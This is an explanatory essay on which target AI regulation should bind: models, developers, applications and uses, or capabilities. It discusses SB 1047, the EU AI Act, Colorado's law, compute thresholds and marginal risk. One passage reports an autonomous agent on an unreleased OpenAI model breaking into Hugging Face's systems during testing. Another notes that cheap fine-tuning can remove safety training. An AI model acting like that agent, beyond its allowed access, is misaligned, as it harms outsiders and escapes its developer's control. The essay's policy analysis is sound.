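# Regulating AI models, applications or dangerous capabilities, and the problem of publicly available information

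## What can AI regulation be aimed at?

Artificial intelligence (AI) regulation is the set of laws and official rules that govern how people build, sell and use AI. Part of it concerns catastrophic misuse, such as using AI to help make a biological weapon or to attack computer networks on a large scale. Legislators who want to prevent such misuse must first decide whom or what their rule will bind. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) calls this the regulatory target. It could be the AI itself, the company that builds it, the uses other people make of it, or particular dangerous abilities. The choice is difficult because many people and firms are involved between the collection of training data and a harmful act, and because much of what an AI can tell a would-be attacker is already in libraries and on the open web.

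### From training data to a harmful act

In a hypothetical case, one company trains a general chatbot. A second company buys access to it and turns it into a laboratory assistant, which it sells to universities and biotechnology firms to help their staff find papers and plan experiments. Someone then asks the assistant for help with a dangerous pathogen.

The chatbot starts as a very large collection of text. A rule could require whoever compiles the collection to record where it came from, or to leave out a narrow class of hazardous papers. Training on that text takes many specialised chips, often in a data centre owned by someone else. In *Regulating the AI Frontier*, a summary of workshops held when the first proposals for regulating advanced AI appeared, Toner and Fist suggested that data centre owners could be required to check the identity of their largest customers and ask what they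 plan to do with the computing power.

Training produces a model, which consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and the architecture that determines how a computer uses them to turn an input into an output. The chatbot's model is a foundation model, meaning that it learned from broad data and can adapt to many tasks. If it is also among the most capable models of its day, people call it a frontier model. A rule aimed at the model would naturally apply to its developer. It could require the developer to register the model, report how much computation the training took, test whether the model gives expert help with weapons, or protect the parameters from theft.

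What a rule can require depends largely on how the developer releases the model. If customers use the model over the internet, a rule could require the developer or the hosting firm to watch for suspicious requests and close accounts. If the developer publishes the parameters for anyone to download, run and alter (an open-weight model), there are no accounts to close, so a rule has to take effect before publication or bind the people who download the model.

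Next, the laboratory company may fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on the company's own material. It writes standing instructions that go to the model with every question, connects a searchable library of scientific papers, and adds filters that block some questions and answers. The result is an application, a product that uses a model for a particular purpose. A rule for applications could require the company to confirm that its customers work in real laboratories, keep records of what they ask, or refuse questions on certain topics.

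Finally, regulation can target the user and the act. A law could punish the rare person who questions an AI laboratory assistant with a weapon in mind, but not the vaccine researcher who asks an ordinary question. Wang and colleagues describe the steps towards harm as a risk chain. In biology, it runs from a bad intention to an idea, then to biological data, and then to a live agent that somebody must still grow, test and release. Along the way, a person faces physical barriers, such as access to materials and laboratories, as well as economic barriers and epistemic barriers, meaning gaps in knowledge and training. The assistant's answers mainly lower the epistemic barriers, though they may also save time and money. Rules aimed at the later steps bind people who may have nothing to do with AI, such as suppliers who screen orders for biological materials, researchers who need a licence, and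 laboratories that must keep their stocks secure.

### The four targets

A model-based rule applies to a trained model regardless of how anyone later uses it. The best-known American attempt was California's Senate Bill 1047, which the state's governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as a multiplication) and, after an amendment, cost more than $100 million in computing. The bill would have imposed duties on the developer of a chatbot above these thresholds even if no laboratory company had ever bought access to it.

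An entity-based rule is aimed at the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, suggest that such a rule could apply once a company's yearly spending on AI research, or on computing, passes a certain amount. The rule can then cover conduct that has little to do with any one model's properties, such as how the company guards its secret algorithms or watches for employees who might sabotage its safety systems. A proposal in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, is also aimed at companies. It would have a self-regulatory organisation write rules that bind every frontier developer.

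A use-based rule regulates the application, or what a person does with it. The laboratory assistant might have to meet strict conditions, while an application that writes children's stories, built on the same chatbot, would have to meet different ones. The duties could fall on the firm that sells the assistant, the university that installs it or the scientist who uses it.

A capability-based rule covers only models with a specified ability that could contribute materially to mass harm, such as the ability to give a novice expert-level help with a biological weapon. In its pure form, the rule covers these models regardless of their size or price, so someone has to test for the ability and decide what counts as having it.

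Koonin (2026) distinguishes only two targets of regulation: the application of AI within a country and the development of ever more capable AI at the global frontier.

Even the word "frontier" can refer to two different targets. Toner and Fist noted that some people use it for models at or beyond the current cutting edge, and others for any model above a certain level of risk. The imaginary chatbot might be a frontier model in both senses on the day of its release. Three years later it would no longer be at the cutting edge, but it would still be above the risk threshold, since the model itself had not changed. Official terms don't resolve the ambiguity. A since-rescinded American executive order used the term "dual-use foundation models", and the European Union's AI Act uses "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the legal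 research group LawAI, treats both phrases, along with "frontier model", as attempts to name a similar class, but warns that they are not synonyms.

### How one law can use several targets

Few proposals stay inside one of these categories, because a law has to settle both whom it covers and what those people must do. Ball and Ramakrishnan call the first the trigger and the second the substance. The trigger in Senate Bill 1047 was the computation and cost of training a model, while its substance concerned the harm that the model might enable people to do. Developers would have had to file safety plans explaining how they would test for and reduce the risk of "critical harms", meaning certain events with mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage.

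The EU's AI Act mixes targets even in deciding which models pose systemic risk, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes. By default, a model counts if it took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. The regulator may also consider other criteria, such as the model's results on capability tests and whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can raise an alert about a model that the thresholds miss. Providers of such models must assess and mitigate the systemic risks.

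Such mixtures are partly due to timing. A developer can estimate training computation before training begins, but can test a model only once it exists and count its users only after release. A duty about handling training data comes too late if the developer learns only after release that it applied. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that computation, if legislators use it at all, may serve best as an easy first filter for choosing which developers to examine more closely.

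The categories are a little loose. Ball and Ramakrishnan treat training computation as a property of the model, while Bommasani and colleagues classify it under costs and use "model-level" for things like test performance. People who agree on everything in a bill can therefore disagree about whether it regulates models.

### Where the model ends and the system begins

Laws that give model suppliers and application suppliers different duties need a boundary between models and applications. Legal texts usually call the application, including the model inside it, an AI system. The AI Act relies on this distinction, but Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, found no clear and consistent boundary in existing definitions. They screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of a system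 and related terms, and 43 definitions of a model.

They trace much of the confusion to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose wording the EU and several standards bodies adapted. In 2019 the OECD described a model as a representation of the environment in which a system operates. By 2024 it also called a model the core component that turns inputs into outputs, which fits a chatbot much better but makes it harder to say where the model ends. The OECD said it was deliberately leaving questions of liability aside, but the EU then attached legal duties to the terms it had adapted.

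Sun and colleagues propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and that a system consists of one or more models, an interface to the outside world, and whatever connects the parts. They classify each additional piece by whether it is a component with trained parameters. This test gives the following results for the laboratory assistant.

| Part of the laboratory assistant | Part of the model? |
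|---|---|
| The chatbot's parameters | Yes |
| A small add-on of extra parameters from fine-tuning | Yes |
| The company's standing instructions | No |
| The searchable library of papers | No |
| The user's question | No |
| A filter on questions or answers | Perhaps, if the filter has trained parameters of its own |

The library matters most here. Suppose the assistant gives a worrying answer by combining three papers that the laboratory company put in the library. The chatbot's developer may never have seen those papers, and a test of the model alone would not have included them, yet the model provided the skill to combine them. The filter is also hard to classify. Sun and colleagues answer "maybe" in their table, but when they discuss European law they place filters outside the model, though they accept that a model's provider may use them to reduce the model's risks.

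Courts and regulators have already faced versions of this problem. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app that ran on another company's model, of producing obscene material for profit. The developers argued that the model could already write such material and that their app only exposed this ability. The court looked instead at what they had added, including their changes to the standing instructions and how they had set the safety limits. Italy's data protection authority faced a different difficulty in 2023, when it restricted the ChatGPT service partly because of the personal data OpenAI had used in training. The order applied to the service, although the effects of the data were in the model's parameters. OpenAI supplied both and could answer for each, but if two companies had been involved, it would have been less clear who could comply.

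Even with a definition of a model, it can be unclear when a changed model becomes a new one. The answer determines whether the laboratory company takes on a model developer's duties as well as its own when it fine-tunes the chatbot. Under European Commission guidelines, a modification may create a new model if it uses a third of the computation that went into the original. Sun and colleagues doubt that computation is the right measure, since light fine-tuning can remove a model's safety training while much heavier fine-tuning may change little.

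### Public information, uplift and marginal risk

Everything in the assistant's library is already in print. Discussing whether that matters takes several terms that are easy to run together.

Knowledge and tools are dual-use if they can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. For example, someone with a locksmith's skills could use them to let in a tenant who has lost the key or to burgle the home.

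Information is available if it exists somewhere the public may lawfully reach it. A country's tax code is available, since anyone may read it. Information's accessibility depends on how much time, skill and money a given person needs to find, understand and apply it. An accountant may find the right deduction in ten minutes, while a first-time taxpayer may spend a weekend with the same code and still get it wrong.

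Uplift is how much a model increases a person's chance of success, or the harm they can do, compared with the tools they would otherwise use, which are the baseline. Suppose beginners with a cookbook bake a decent loaf 3 times in 10, and similar beginners who can also telephone a baker manage it 6 times in 10. The baker's uplift over the cookbook is 30 percentage points. If beginners with no cookbook succeed only 1 time in 10, the cookbook and baker together give an uplift of 50 points over that baseline. This uplift is larger only because the baseline is lower, since the group with the baker still succeeds 6 times in 10.

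A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds to what exists without it. Bommasani and colleagues advise policymakers to focus on marginal risk and ask whether foundation models bring dangers beyond those society already accepts from earlier technology such as search engines. For example, the marginal risk of a second fireworks shop in a small town is the number of extra injuries it causes. That number may be close to zero if people just switch shops, and much higher if the new shop attracts people who had never bought fireworks.

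Uplift and marginal risk are related but distinct, as a rough formula makes plain. Let *N* be the number of people who attempt some harm, *p* their average chance of success and *H* the average damage from a success. The expected harm is *N* × *p* × *H*, and the marginal risk of a model is the difference between that product with the model and without it:

marginal risk = (*N*₁ × *p*₁ × *H*₁) − (*N*₀ × *p*₀ × *H*₀)

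The subscript 1 denotes the world with the model, and 0 the world without it. Uplift is an increase in *p* or *H*. A model that gives each person very little uplift could still add risk if it leads more people to attempt harm, which raises *N*. Large uplift for people who would never attempt harm does not change the result.

Anyone drafting a law against catastrophic misuse has to decide whether it should regulate the chatbot's model, its developer, the laboratory assistant and its users, or the ability to help with a weapon. They also have to decide whether the law should treat the assistant's answer differently if every fact in it was already public.

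## Why regulate applications and uses rather than models?

The best-known argument for regulating applications comes from the 2024 dispute over California's Senate Bill 1047. According to *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024), the bill would have required developers to produce safety plans, take "reasonable care" to avoid causing or enabling catastrophic harm, and build a way to shut down models still under their control. Outside auditors would have checked their safety controls every year.

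Some opponents agreed that AI could do harm but thought the bill had the wrong target. They argued that the risk of a general-purpose technology depends on how people use it, and that a developer cannot foresee or prevent every misuse. They also said that existing laws and regulators already cover harmful uses, and that rules on models burden researchers, small firms and anyone who publishes a model's parameters.

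### The electric motor

In *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024), Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the online education company Coursera, illustrates the first premise with electric motors. He calls a motor a technology, meaning a tool with many uses. It becomes part of an application when someone puts it in a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If the law made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use, they would close down or make motors too weak to be useful, and the public would lose both blenders and bombs. Regulators can instead work out what makes a blender safe, and legislatures can ban certain munitions outright.

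Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the way AI products differ. A hiring tool raises concerns about discrimination, and a legal drafting tool raises concerns about client confidentiality. If both use the same model, they share little besides technical properties, such as the model's size and the computation used to train it. Wang and colleagues argue that rules based on such properties are broad but shallow, and that companies can design around them. For example, European law on genetically modified crops targeted one technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers switched to causing random mutations with chemicals and radiation, a method that may be at least as risky. They therefore recommend that regulators generally decide what to regulate based on what an AI system does and the consequences it has.

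Risk depends on use, but that doesn't show that the law should regulate only use. Farmers use ammonium nitrate as fertilizer, but terrorists have made bombs from it, so many governments control who can buy it. In Understanding AI's *Governor Newsom vetoed California's most controversial AI safety bill* (2024), the journalist Timothy Lee compared models to computer chips, which can go into a smartphone or a hidden camera. A reader replied in the comments that if AI might become as dangerous as nuclear weapons, it would make sense to regulate its components more like fissile material.

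Ng could answer that fertiliser controls cover a few chemicals with a known record of harm, whereas the good uses of a model vastly outnumber the bad ones. But fertiliser also has far more good uses than bad ones. The important question is how much a model adds to the worst harms, which cannot be answered by analogy.

### What a developer can foresee

In an August 2024 TIME article, Ng added that a motor manufacturer cannot guarantee that nobody will use its product in a bomb, just as a pencil manufacturer cannot guarantee that nobody will write illegal speech. The law often works in a similar way. As Wang and colleagues explain, people are usually liable only for harm they could have foreseen, and courts don't hold the creators of the telephone liable for crimes that people organise by phone. A company that supplies one component of a product is generally liable for an injury only if the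 component was defective or the company played a substantial part in building it into the product.

The version of Senate Bill 1047 that the legislature passed required reasonable care rather than a guarantee. Kohler and Klaus point out that tort law (the law of civil wrongs) already requires this of AI developers. Some misuse is also foreseeable. During the debate over the bill, Anthropic, which develops frontier models, warned that its work with biodefence and cyber experts suggested there could be serious misuse within perhaps one to three years. Wang and colleagues generally prefer rules on uses, but even they would not exempt upstream developers from responsibility, because these few companies control the core components.

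The premise is stronger for open-weight models. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024) gives the example of Qwen 2, a Chinese model whose answers on Taiwan matched the Chinese government's position. Other people fine-tuned it for about 0.03% of the original training time, and the resulting model, Dolphin, gave quite different answers. At the time, Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, was proposing to release the original developer from liability only if the fine-tuning used more than 25% of the original computation.

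According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, the final bill would have covered third parties who spent at least $10 million developing or modifying the original model. Someone who only wants to remove a model's safety training can spend far less than that, so the original developer might have remained responsible for the result. A supporter of the bill could say that developers know this in advance and should take it into account before they publish a model. Opponents feared that developers who did so might decide the safest course was never to publish.

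### Context the model cannot see

In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that a model usually lacks the information needed to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Their main example is phishing, in which an attacker sends an email that tricks someone into opening a malicious link or file. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment, which the attacker doesn't need to show the model. A model could therefore avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails, including ordinary marketing.

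They apply the same reasoning to biology. In their view, information on how to create pathogens is readily available on the internet, and Senate Bill 1047 excluded harm from publicly accessible information. The hard parts are obtaining materials, doing the laboratory work and spreading the agent. AI might help with these steps too, but most of the questions a bioterrorist would ask it would be about synthetic biology in general. A model would therefore have to refuse to help with any bioengineering to be sure of never helping a bioterrorist.

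Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse should be outside the model. Email scanners and lists of malicious websites already stop a lot of phishing, whether a person or a model wrote it. Companies that host models could also have a duty to monitor for misuse and report it. An analyst who reviews hundreds of queries from one account has much more information than a model has when answering a single query. Narayanan and Kapoor still see a role for testing models, chiefly to give early warning of what attackers can do.

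In a reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe argued that some safety measures make sense at the model level and others at the level of the system or its context. A correction to the original essay partly supports him. Narayanan and Kapoor had first listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as an exception to their rule. They withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the subject consented, but added that refusing to make any nude images is a worthwhile trade-off for many developers, while refusing to write any emails is hard to justify.

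It can be reasonable for a model to refuse a whole category of requests, even when it can't tell which ones are legitimate, if the possible harm is large and legitimate users lose little. Whether weapons biology is such a category depends on how much the dangerous questions overlap with ordinary ones. Refusing all questions about bioengineering would do great harm to medicine. The harm would be much smaller if the model refused only a small set of questions that few researchers need to ask, though a patient attacker might get around the refusals by asking only ordinary ones.

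The essay dates from March 2024, when people mostly used models to produce text. A model that can find and exploit flaws in software could carry out part of an attack itself, which an electric motor can't do. AI Central's *Free to Build* (2026), a newsletter article, reports that this ability in Anthropic's Mythos model helped prompt an American executive order in June 2026. The order asks developers to voluntarily give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before wider release. The context of use still matters for such a model, because security teams also attack their own networks to find weaknesses.

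### Laws that already apply

Howard notes that someone who uses AI to steal, make illicit drugs or illegally influence an election is already breaking the law. Regulators also know their own industries, so an agency that approves medical devices is better placed to judge a diagnostic application than an office that examines models in general. Legislators can fill gaps in the law with narrow statutes. In TIME, Ng gives the example of the Defiance Act, a bill against sexual deepfakes that the US Senate passed unanimously in July 2024.

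One objection is that sector regulators may contradict each other or leave some uses uncovered. The British government, which relies heavily on such regulators, admitted in 2021 that its approach could produce inconsistent rules and overlapping mandates. It's also unclear which regulator would be responsible for a general chatbot that discusses medicine in one conversation and chemistry in the next.

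Legislators can correct these problems as they appear, at least for harms that are frequent and individually limited. For example, they can study the first thousand deepfakes and then write a better law. This approach doesn't work for biological attacks, because a single one could kill a large number of people.

### The burden on open models

Howard distinguishes between releasing a model, which means handing over its weights and code, and deploying it, which means running it as part of a working system. Howard wants legislators to regulate only deployment. Companies such as OpenAI and Google mostly deploy their best models without releasing them, so a rule that applies on release would mainly affect their open-weight competitors. Ng adds that academics need open models to study how advanced AI fails, and that discouraging release could therefore make AI less safe.

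Supporters of Senate Bill 1047 answered that its cost threshold excluded small firms and university laboratories. They also said the bill merely formalised promises that most large developers had made voluntarily, and that amendments had largely dealt with the worries about open source.

But small firms and academics often build on large models that other companies publish. Lee could easily imagine lawyers at Meta, which published the Llama models, deciding that releasing a model above the bill's threshold was too risky. This concern is much weaker for closed models. Understanding AI suggests that the bill might have succeeded if it had covered only those, because the big laboratories were already taking many of the required precautions and could easily afford the rest. Lee also acknowledges that rules on applications could easily end up stricter than rules on models, and more burdensome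 for companies that sell AI products.

### The veto of Senate Bill 1047

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that a law about only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk environment, involved critical decisions or used sensitive data, while applying strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

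These objections support different conclusions. The one about context is close to Ng's argument. The one about smaller models is an argument against using cost and computation to measure danger, and a legislature could address it by regulating more models, including small ones with dangerous abilities.

Although he vetoed the bill, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and said that rules should rest on evidence about what AI systems can do. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a co-sponsor of the bill, called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble" in a press release from the California State Senate.

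California has since enacted a frontier model law, Senate Bill 53. National Law Review's *Colorado’s Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* (2026) groups it with New York's RAISE Act and a 2026 Illinois law as state laws aimed at the developers of the most advanced models.

### The distinction in law

Britain adopted the distinction between use and technology well before the Californian dispute. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces the policy back to 2018, when the government preferred to have existing regulators govern AI at the point of use. A 2022 policy paper said that "we should regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself". The communications and financial regulators would each deal with AI in their own field, preferably through guidance.

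After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the government set up an AI Safety Institute to monitor the risks of advanced models, but it did not regulate their development. The government elected in 2024 promised to regulate it. Ritchie and colleagues, writing in 2025, reported that it had not yet done so and recommended a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI development.

Colorado has gone further in regulating particular uses. Its 2024 AI Act would have required businesses to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI systems and to assess the systems' impact every year. In May 2026, before the act took effect, the state replaced it with a narrower law. The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers automated technology that materially influences an important decision about a person's education, job, housing, finances, insurance, health care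 or public services.

Colorado's AI law covers a program that ranks job applicants, even if a manager reviews every ranking. It does not apply if the employer uses the same model only to translate or summarise the applications, as Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) explains. Employers that use a ranking tool must tell applicants about it in advance. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) adds that they must explain an adverse decision within 30 days and, where commercially reasonable, have a trained person reconsider it on request. The developer must tell its customers the tool's purpose, the kinds of data used to train it and its limitations. Whether the law applies therefore depends on how the model is used, even though some of the duties fall on the developer.

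The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Mondaq's *Colorado’s Proposed ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that xAI, a developer of frontier models, is challenging it in federal court. The court has barred the attorney general from starting enforcement for a set period, so enforcement may begin after the law's duties take effect. The law has little bearing on catastrophic misuse, because the imaginary laboratory assistant doesn't influence anybody's job or loan when it answers a question about a pathogen.

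US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June 2026. It would bar states for three years from passing or enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but leave them full authority over deployment. The draft would also impose binding federal requirements on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and give a federal centre $100 million a year to oversee evaluations of frontier models. AI Central's description of the draft as leaving the way AI is built to the builders therefore seems too strong.

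The draft is therefore largely about which level of government may regulate development. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, condemned it for taking away states' authority to protect consumers, workers and children. If the federal requirements were weak, a state could not make up for that with rules about hiring or lending.

Congress has made little progress on AI regulation since then, and the National Law Review later wrote that congressional efforts had "sputtered". Meanwhile, states kept regulating developers. In July, Illinois passed its law requiring certain large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents and, from 2028, undergo annual independent audits.

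### The attacker who is not a deployer

Rules about uses work best on people who can be expected to follow them. An employer will probably send the notices that Colorado requires, because regulators can find it and it has a reputation and money to lose. A person planning mass murder won't follow such rules, and if they download an open-weight model and run it at home, no regulator will know, even though they are deploying it in Howard's sense.

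The criminal law applies to this person, but mostly after the event. It prevents attacks mainly by deterring people from trying, which lowers *N*, the number of attempts. Mass murder already carries about the most severe penalties a state imposes, so a new offence of committing it with AI would probably deter few more people. Lawsuits would add little, since no individual could pay for the damage from an epidemic.

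A defender of use-based rules can answer that the law should bind the businesses an attacker might use, such as the laboratory company, the model's host and firms that sell synthetic DNA. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend something close to this, but their best example is phishing, where defenders have had a couple of decades of constant attacks to learn from. Defenders against a rare catastrophe get much less practice, and a privately run model has no host to monitor it.

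Wang and colleagues make an exception to their recommendation for this kind of case. They accept rules based on a model's technical properties if rules on uses are demonstrably impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the harms. They compare catastrophic AI risks to nuclear safety, where the law restricts access to materials and sets safety procedures in advance because nobody can undo the contamination.

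Parts of the technology industry accept a similar exception. In Colorado Politics' *Trump AI framework puts ball in Congress's court*, Liz O'Bagy of TechNet, an industry lobby group, argues that federal law should focus on uses, but she also wants stronger expectations about testing and security for the most advanced models, particularly those with national security implications. People who accept such an exception may still disagree about whether it covers today's models. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a chatbot's information adds much to what a bioterrorist could already find online.

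## Why regulate models or their developers?

Rules about use may not reach an attacker who runs a downloaded model at home, but someone else trained that model, tested it and chose to publish its parameters. The case for regulating models or their developers is that a few organisations make these decisions, and people who later build on or use the models often can't undo them.

### The developer as a control point

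Suppose a hundred companies build laboratory assistants on the imaginary chatbot, and each assistant has a thousand users. A rule about use would apply to 100,000 people, but a rule about the model would apply only to its developer. The real industry is similarly concentrated, so a regulator could get to know the main developers well. Ritchie and colleagues list Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, xAI and Meta, and say that few companies have the resources and expertise to compete with them.

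This concentration also lets one mistake spread widely, since thousands of applications may share a single model's flaws. Ritchie and colleagues compare the developers to the largest banks, which governments regulate at source for similar reasons, though they call this part of their case more speculative.

A developer can also do things that its customers can't, such as changing the training data, training the model to refuse dangerous requests, and testing it before anyone outside has access. It usually knows more than its customers about what the model can do. It also guards the parameters, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's filters and customer checks.

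Some of this control ends when a developer publishes the parameters. Other people can then retrain the model and remove its refusals, often cheaply. If a regulator discovers in June that a model published in May gives expert help with a weapon, it can order the developer to stop distributing the model, but it can't recall the copies. The developer of a hosted model could withdraw it the same day. Tests before release are therefore especially valuable for open-weight models. False alarms are also especially harmful for these models, because they may deprive researchers and small firms of a model they can't get in another form.

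The argument is weaker when the developer is in another country. Five of the six companies are American or have American owners, but DeepSeek is Chinese, and an American law can do little to stop a foreign developer from publishing a model that Americans then download. Smaller countries have even less leverage. Ritchie and colleagues warn that if Britain demands more than companies already do, the companies may leave the British market.

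### Harm before there is an application

Rules about applications cover a model only once somebody has built an application with it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. (An agent is a program that uses a model to take actions.) According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the breach began during an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released. The model had no customers, and no other company had built a product on it. A rule that covered OpenAI's own use of the model would in practice be a rule about developers.

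Existing law may not fill this gap. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that companies are generally liable for harm their employees cause in the course of business, but not for the same harm caused by an AI agent. It suggests clarifying the law so that developers bear the cost of such incidents and take more care to contain their agents.

Even a bill that came two days after OpenAI's disclosure might not have covered the breach. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require certain companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after an incident. As Broadband Breakfast explains, however, the bill covers systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming is testing in which people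 try to make a system misbehave.)

The breach is good evidence that an unreleased model can harm outsiders through computer networks. It is much weaker evidence about biological harm, because someone would normally still have to obtain materials and do the laboratory work.

### Rules at several stages

Ritchie and colleagues answer the slogan "regulate uses, not technology" by pointing out that many industries have rules for both. A drug company must show that a medicine is safe enough to sell, a doctor must prescribe it properly, and the patient may not resell it. An aircraft manufacturer must meet design standards, the airline must maintain the plane, and the pilot must fly it competently. Governments also heavily regulate electricity, which people often compare to AI, as Andrew Ng more or less does in his motor example.

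These examples show that a legislature can regulate at more than one stage, but testing a model may not work as well as testing a medicine. A regulator approves a medicine for particular conditions, and the manufacturer tests it on patients who have them. A general chatbot has no fixed set of uses, so its developer can test for particular dangerous abilities before release but can't test every use that customers will find.

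Ritchie and colleagues take the economic objection more seriously. If frontier AI is important for growth, rules on its development could be expensive. They reply that most of the gains will probably come from using AI throughout the economy, so governments should worry more about barriers to adoption than about modest duties on a few developers. This is plausible if the duties are light, but strict rules on development could also slow adoption, because users can only adopt the models that developers release.

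The European Union's AI Act regulates both uses of AI and the models themselves. It bans a few uses, such as some forms of social scoring, and sets conditions for high-risk ones, such as recruitment. Ritchie and colleagues describe how legislators added rules for general-purpose systems after ChatGPT appeared. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed requiring providers of these systems to give information to the companies that build on them, with an exception for open-source systems. Legislators then added a class of models with systemic risk, and only a handful of models met its threshold of 10²⁵ operations at the time. The Act passed in March 2024 and formally took effect that August.

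Under this arrangement, the developer of a large enough chatbot has duties even if nobody builds a recruitment tool on it, and a company that does build one has its own duties. The two sets of duties also address different problems. A check for bias in hiring, for example, doesn't show whether the same model could help with a cyberattack.

American proposals also combine regulation of models with regulation of applications. In October 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell published a framework that would require independent audits of models capable of catastrophic harm before their release. It would also require human oversight of AI in employment, health care and credit, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology.

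### Choosing a threshold

A rule aimed at models or developers needs a threshold, or it would apply to every student who trains a small model. Bommasani and colleagues distinguish four kinds of threshold, which fail in different ways: those based on the developer, the model's cost, its properties and its impact.

| Threshold | Example | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Number of employees | Companies with the staff to comply | Small companies with powerful models |
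| Cost | Computation used in training | Expensive models, even before training starts | Cheap models with dangerous abilities |
| Model | Results on a test of cyber skills | The dangerous ability itself, whatever the model cost | Abilities that the tests fail to reveal |
| Impact | Number of business users | Models on which much of the economy depends | Unreleased models, and models with few users |

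Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with the threshold that matches the law's purpose. A law meant to spare start-ups can exempt small businesses. If the purpose is to prevent misuse of particular abilities, the natural threshold is a model's results on tests of those abilities. Impact is a good guide to how much would go wrong if a popular model failed, but a poor guide to catastrophic misuse, since one attacker may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

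Regulating dangerous abilities is difficult in practice because people don't yet agree on which tests for them to trust. Legislators also have to consider whether outsiders can check a measurement. Other laboratories can repeat a test of a model's abilities, and a data centre's operator can see roughly how much computing a customer used, but the size of a training data set may be impossible to observe from outside. Bommasani and colleagues warn, citing earlier experience with an AI law in New York, that a law may achieve little if each company decides for itself whether it is covered.

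### Computation as a measure of danger

Legislators have mostly chosen compute thresholds, under which a duty applies above a set amount of training computation. The usual objection is that a small model may be as dangerous as a large one. Governor Newsom raised this objection in his veto of Senate Bill 1047.

Bommasani and colleagues add several technical problems with thresholds based on training computation. Models for text, images and other kinds of data need very different amounts of computation, and better methods keep reducing the amount needed for the same result. Developers increasingly improve answers by using more computation when the model answers a question, which a training threshold doesn't count. They can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one (distillation), which makes it unclear how much of the large model's computation to include. Regulators also can't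 tell from the total who will have access to the model.

The best defence of compute thresholds is that they help identify which models to examine, even though compute doesn't measure danger, much as an airport scanner helps staff decide which bags to open. Compute is useful for this because it has been closely linked to progress. Ritchie and colleagues calculate that the amount used to train the most capable models grew by a factor of 786 million between 2010 and May 2024. They expect that general frontier models will often be the first to develop dangerous abilities. If so, people who test the largest models will usually learn of a new danger before smaller models catch up.

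A filter makes two kinds of error. It can include harmless models, which matters little if the first duty is only to test and report. It can also leave out dangerous ones, and this error grows with time. Suppose an ability first appears in a model trained with *C* operations, and better methods divide the computation needed for that ability by *f* every year. If the threshold stays at *T*, developers can build new models with the ability below the threshold after *t* years, where

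*t* = log(*C*/*T*) / log(*f*)

For example, let *C* be 8 × 10²⁶, *T* be 10²⁶ and *f* be 2. The threshold then works for three years. If methods improve twice as fast, so that *f* is 4, it works for a year and a half. These figures are invented, but the threshold eventually fails for any *f* above 1.

Ritchie and colleagues suggest that Britain could set its threshold either at 10²⁶ training operations or at a tenth of the operations used to train the largest model at any given time. The second option would keep the number of regulated companies small, but the law could miss more of the models it should cover. If the largest model was trained with 5 × 10²⁷ operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁶, and a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would no longer be regulated, even though it was no safer than before. Ritchie and colleagues accept that lawmakers will probably need other criteria too, such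 as training data, number of users or dangerous capabilities.

The objection therefore works against a law that relies on computation alone, but it is much less persuasive against one that uses computation to decide who must run tests and lets officials add smaller models when they find a reason to worry about them. Bommasani and colleagues write that experts who commented on a draft of the California report agreed that compute thresholds have significant flaws, but that some still thought them necessary.

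### Rules attached to the company

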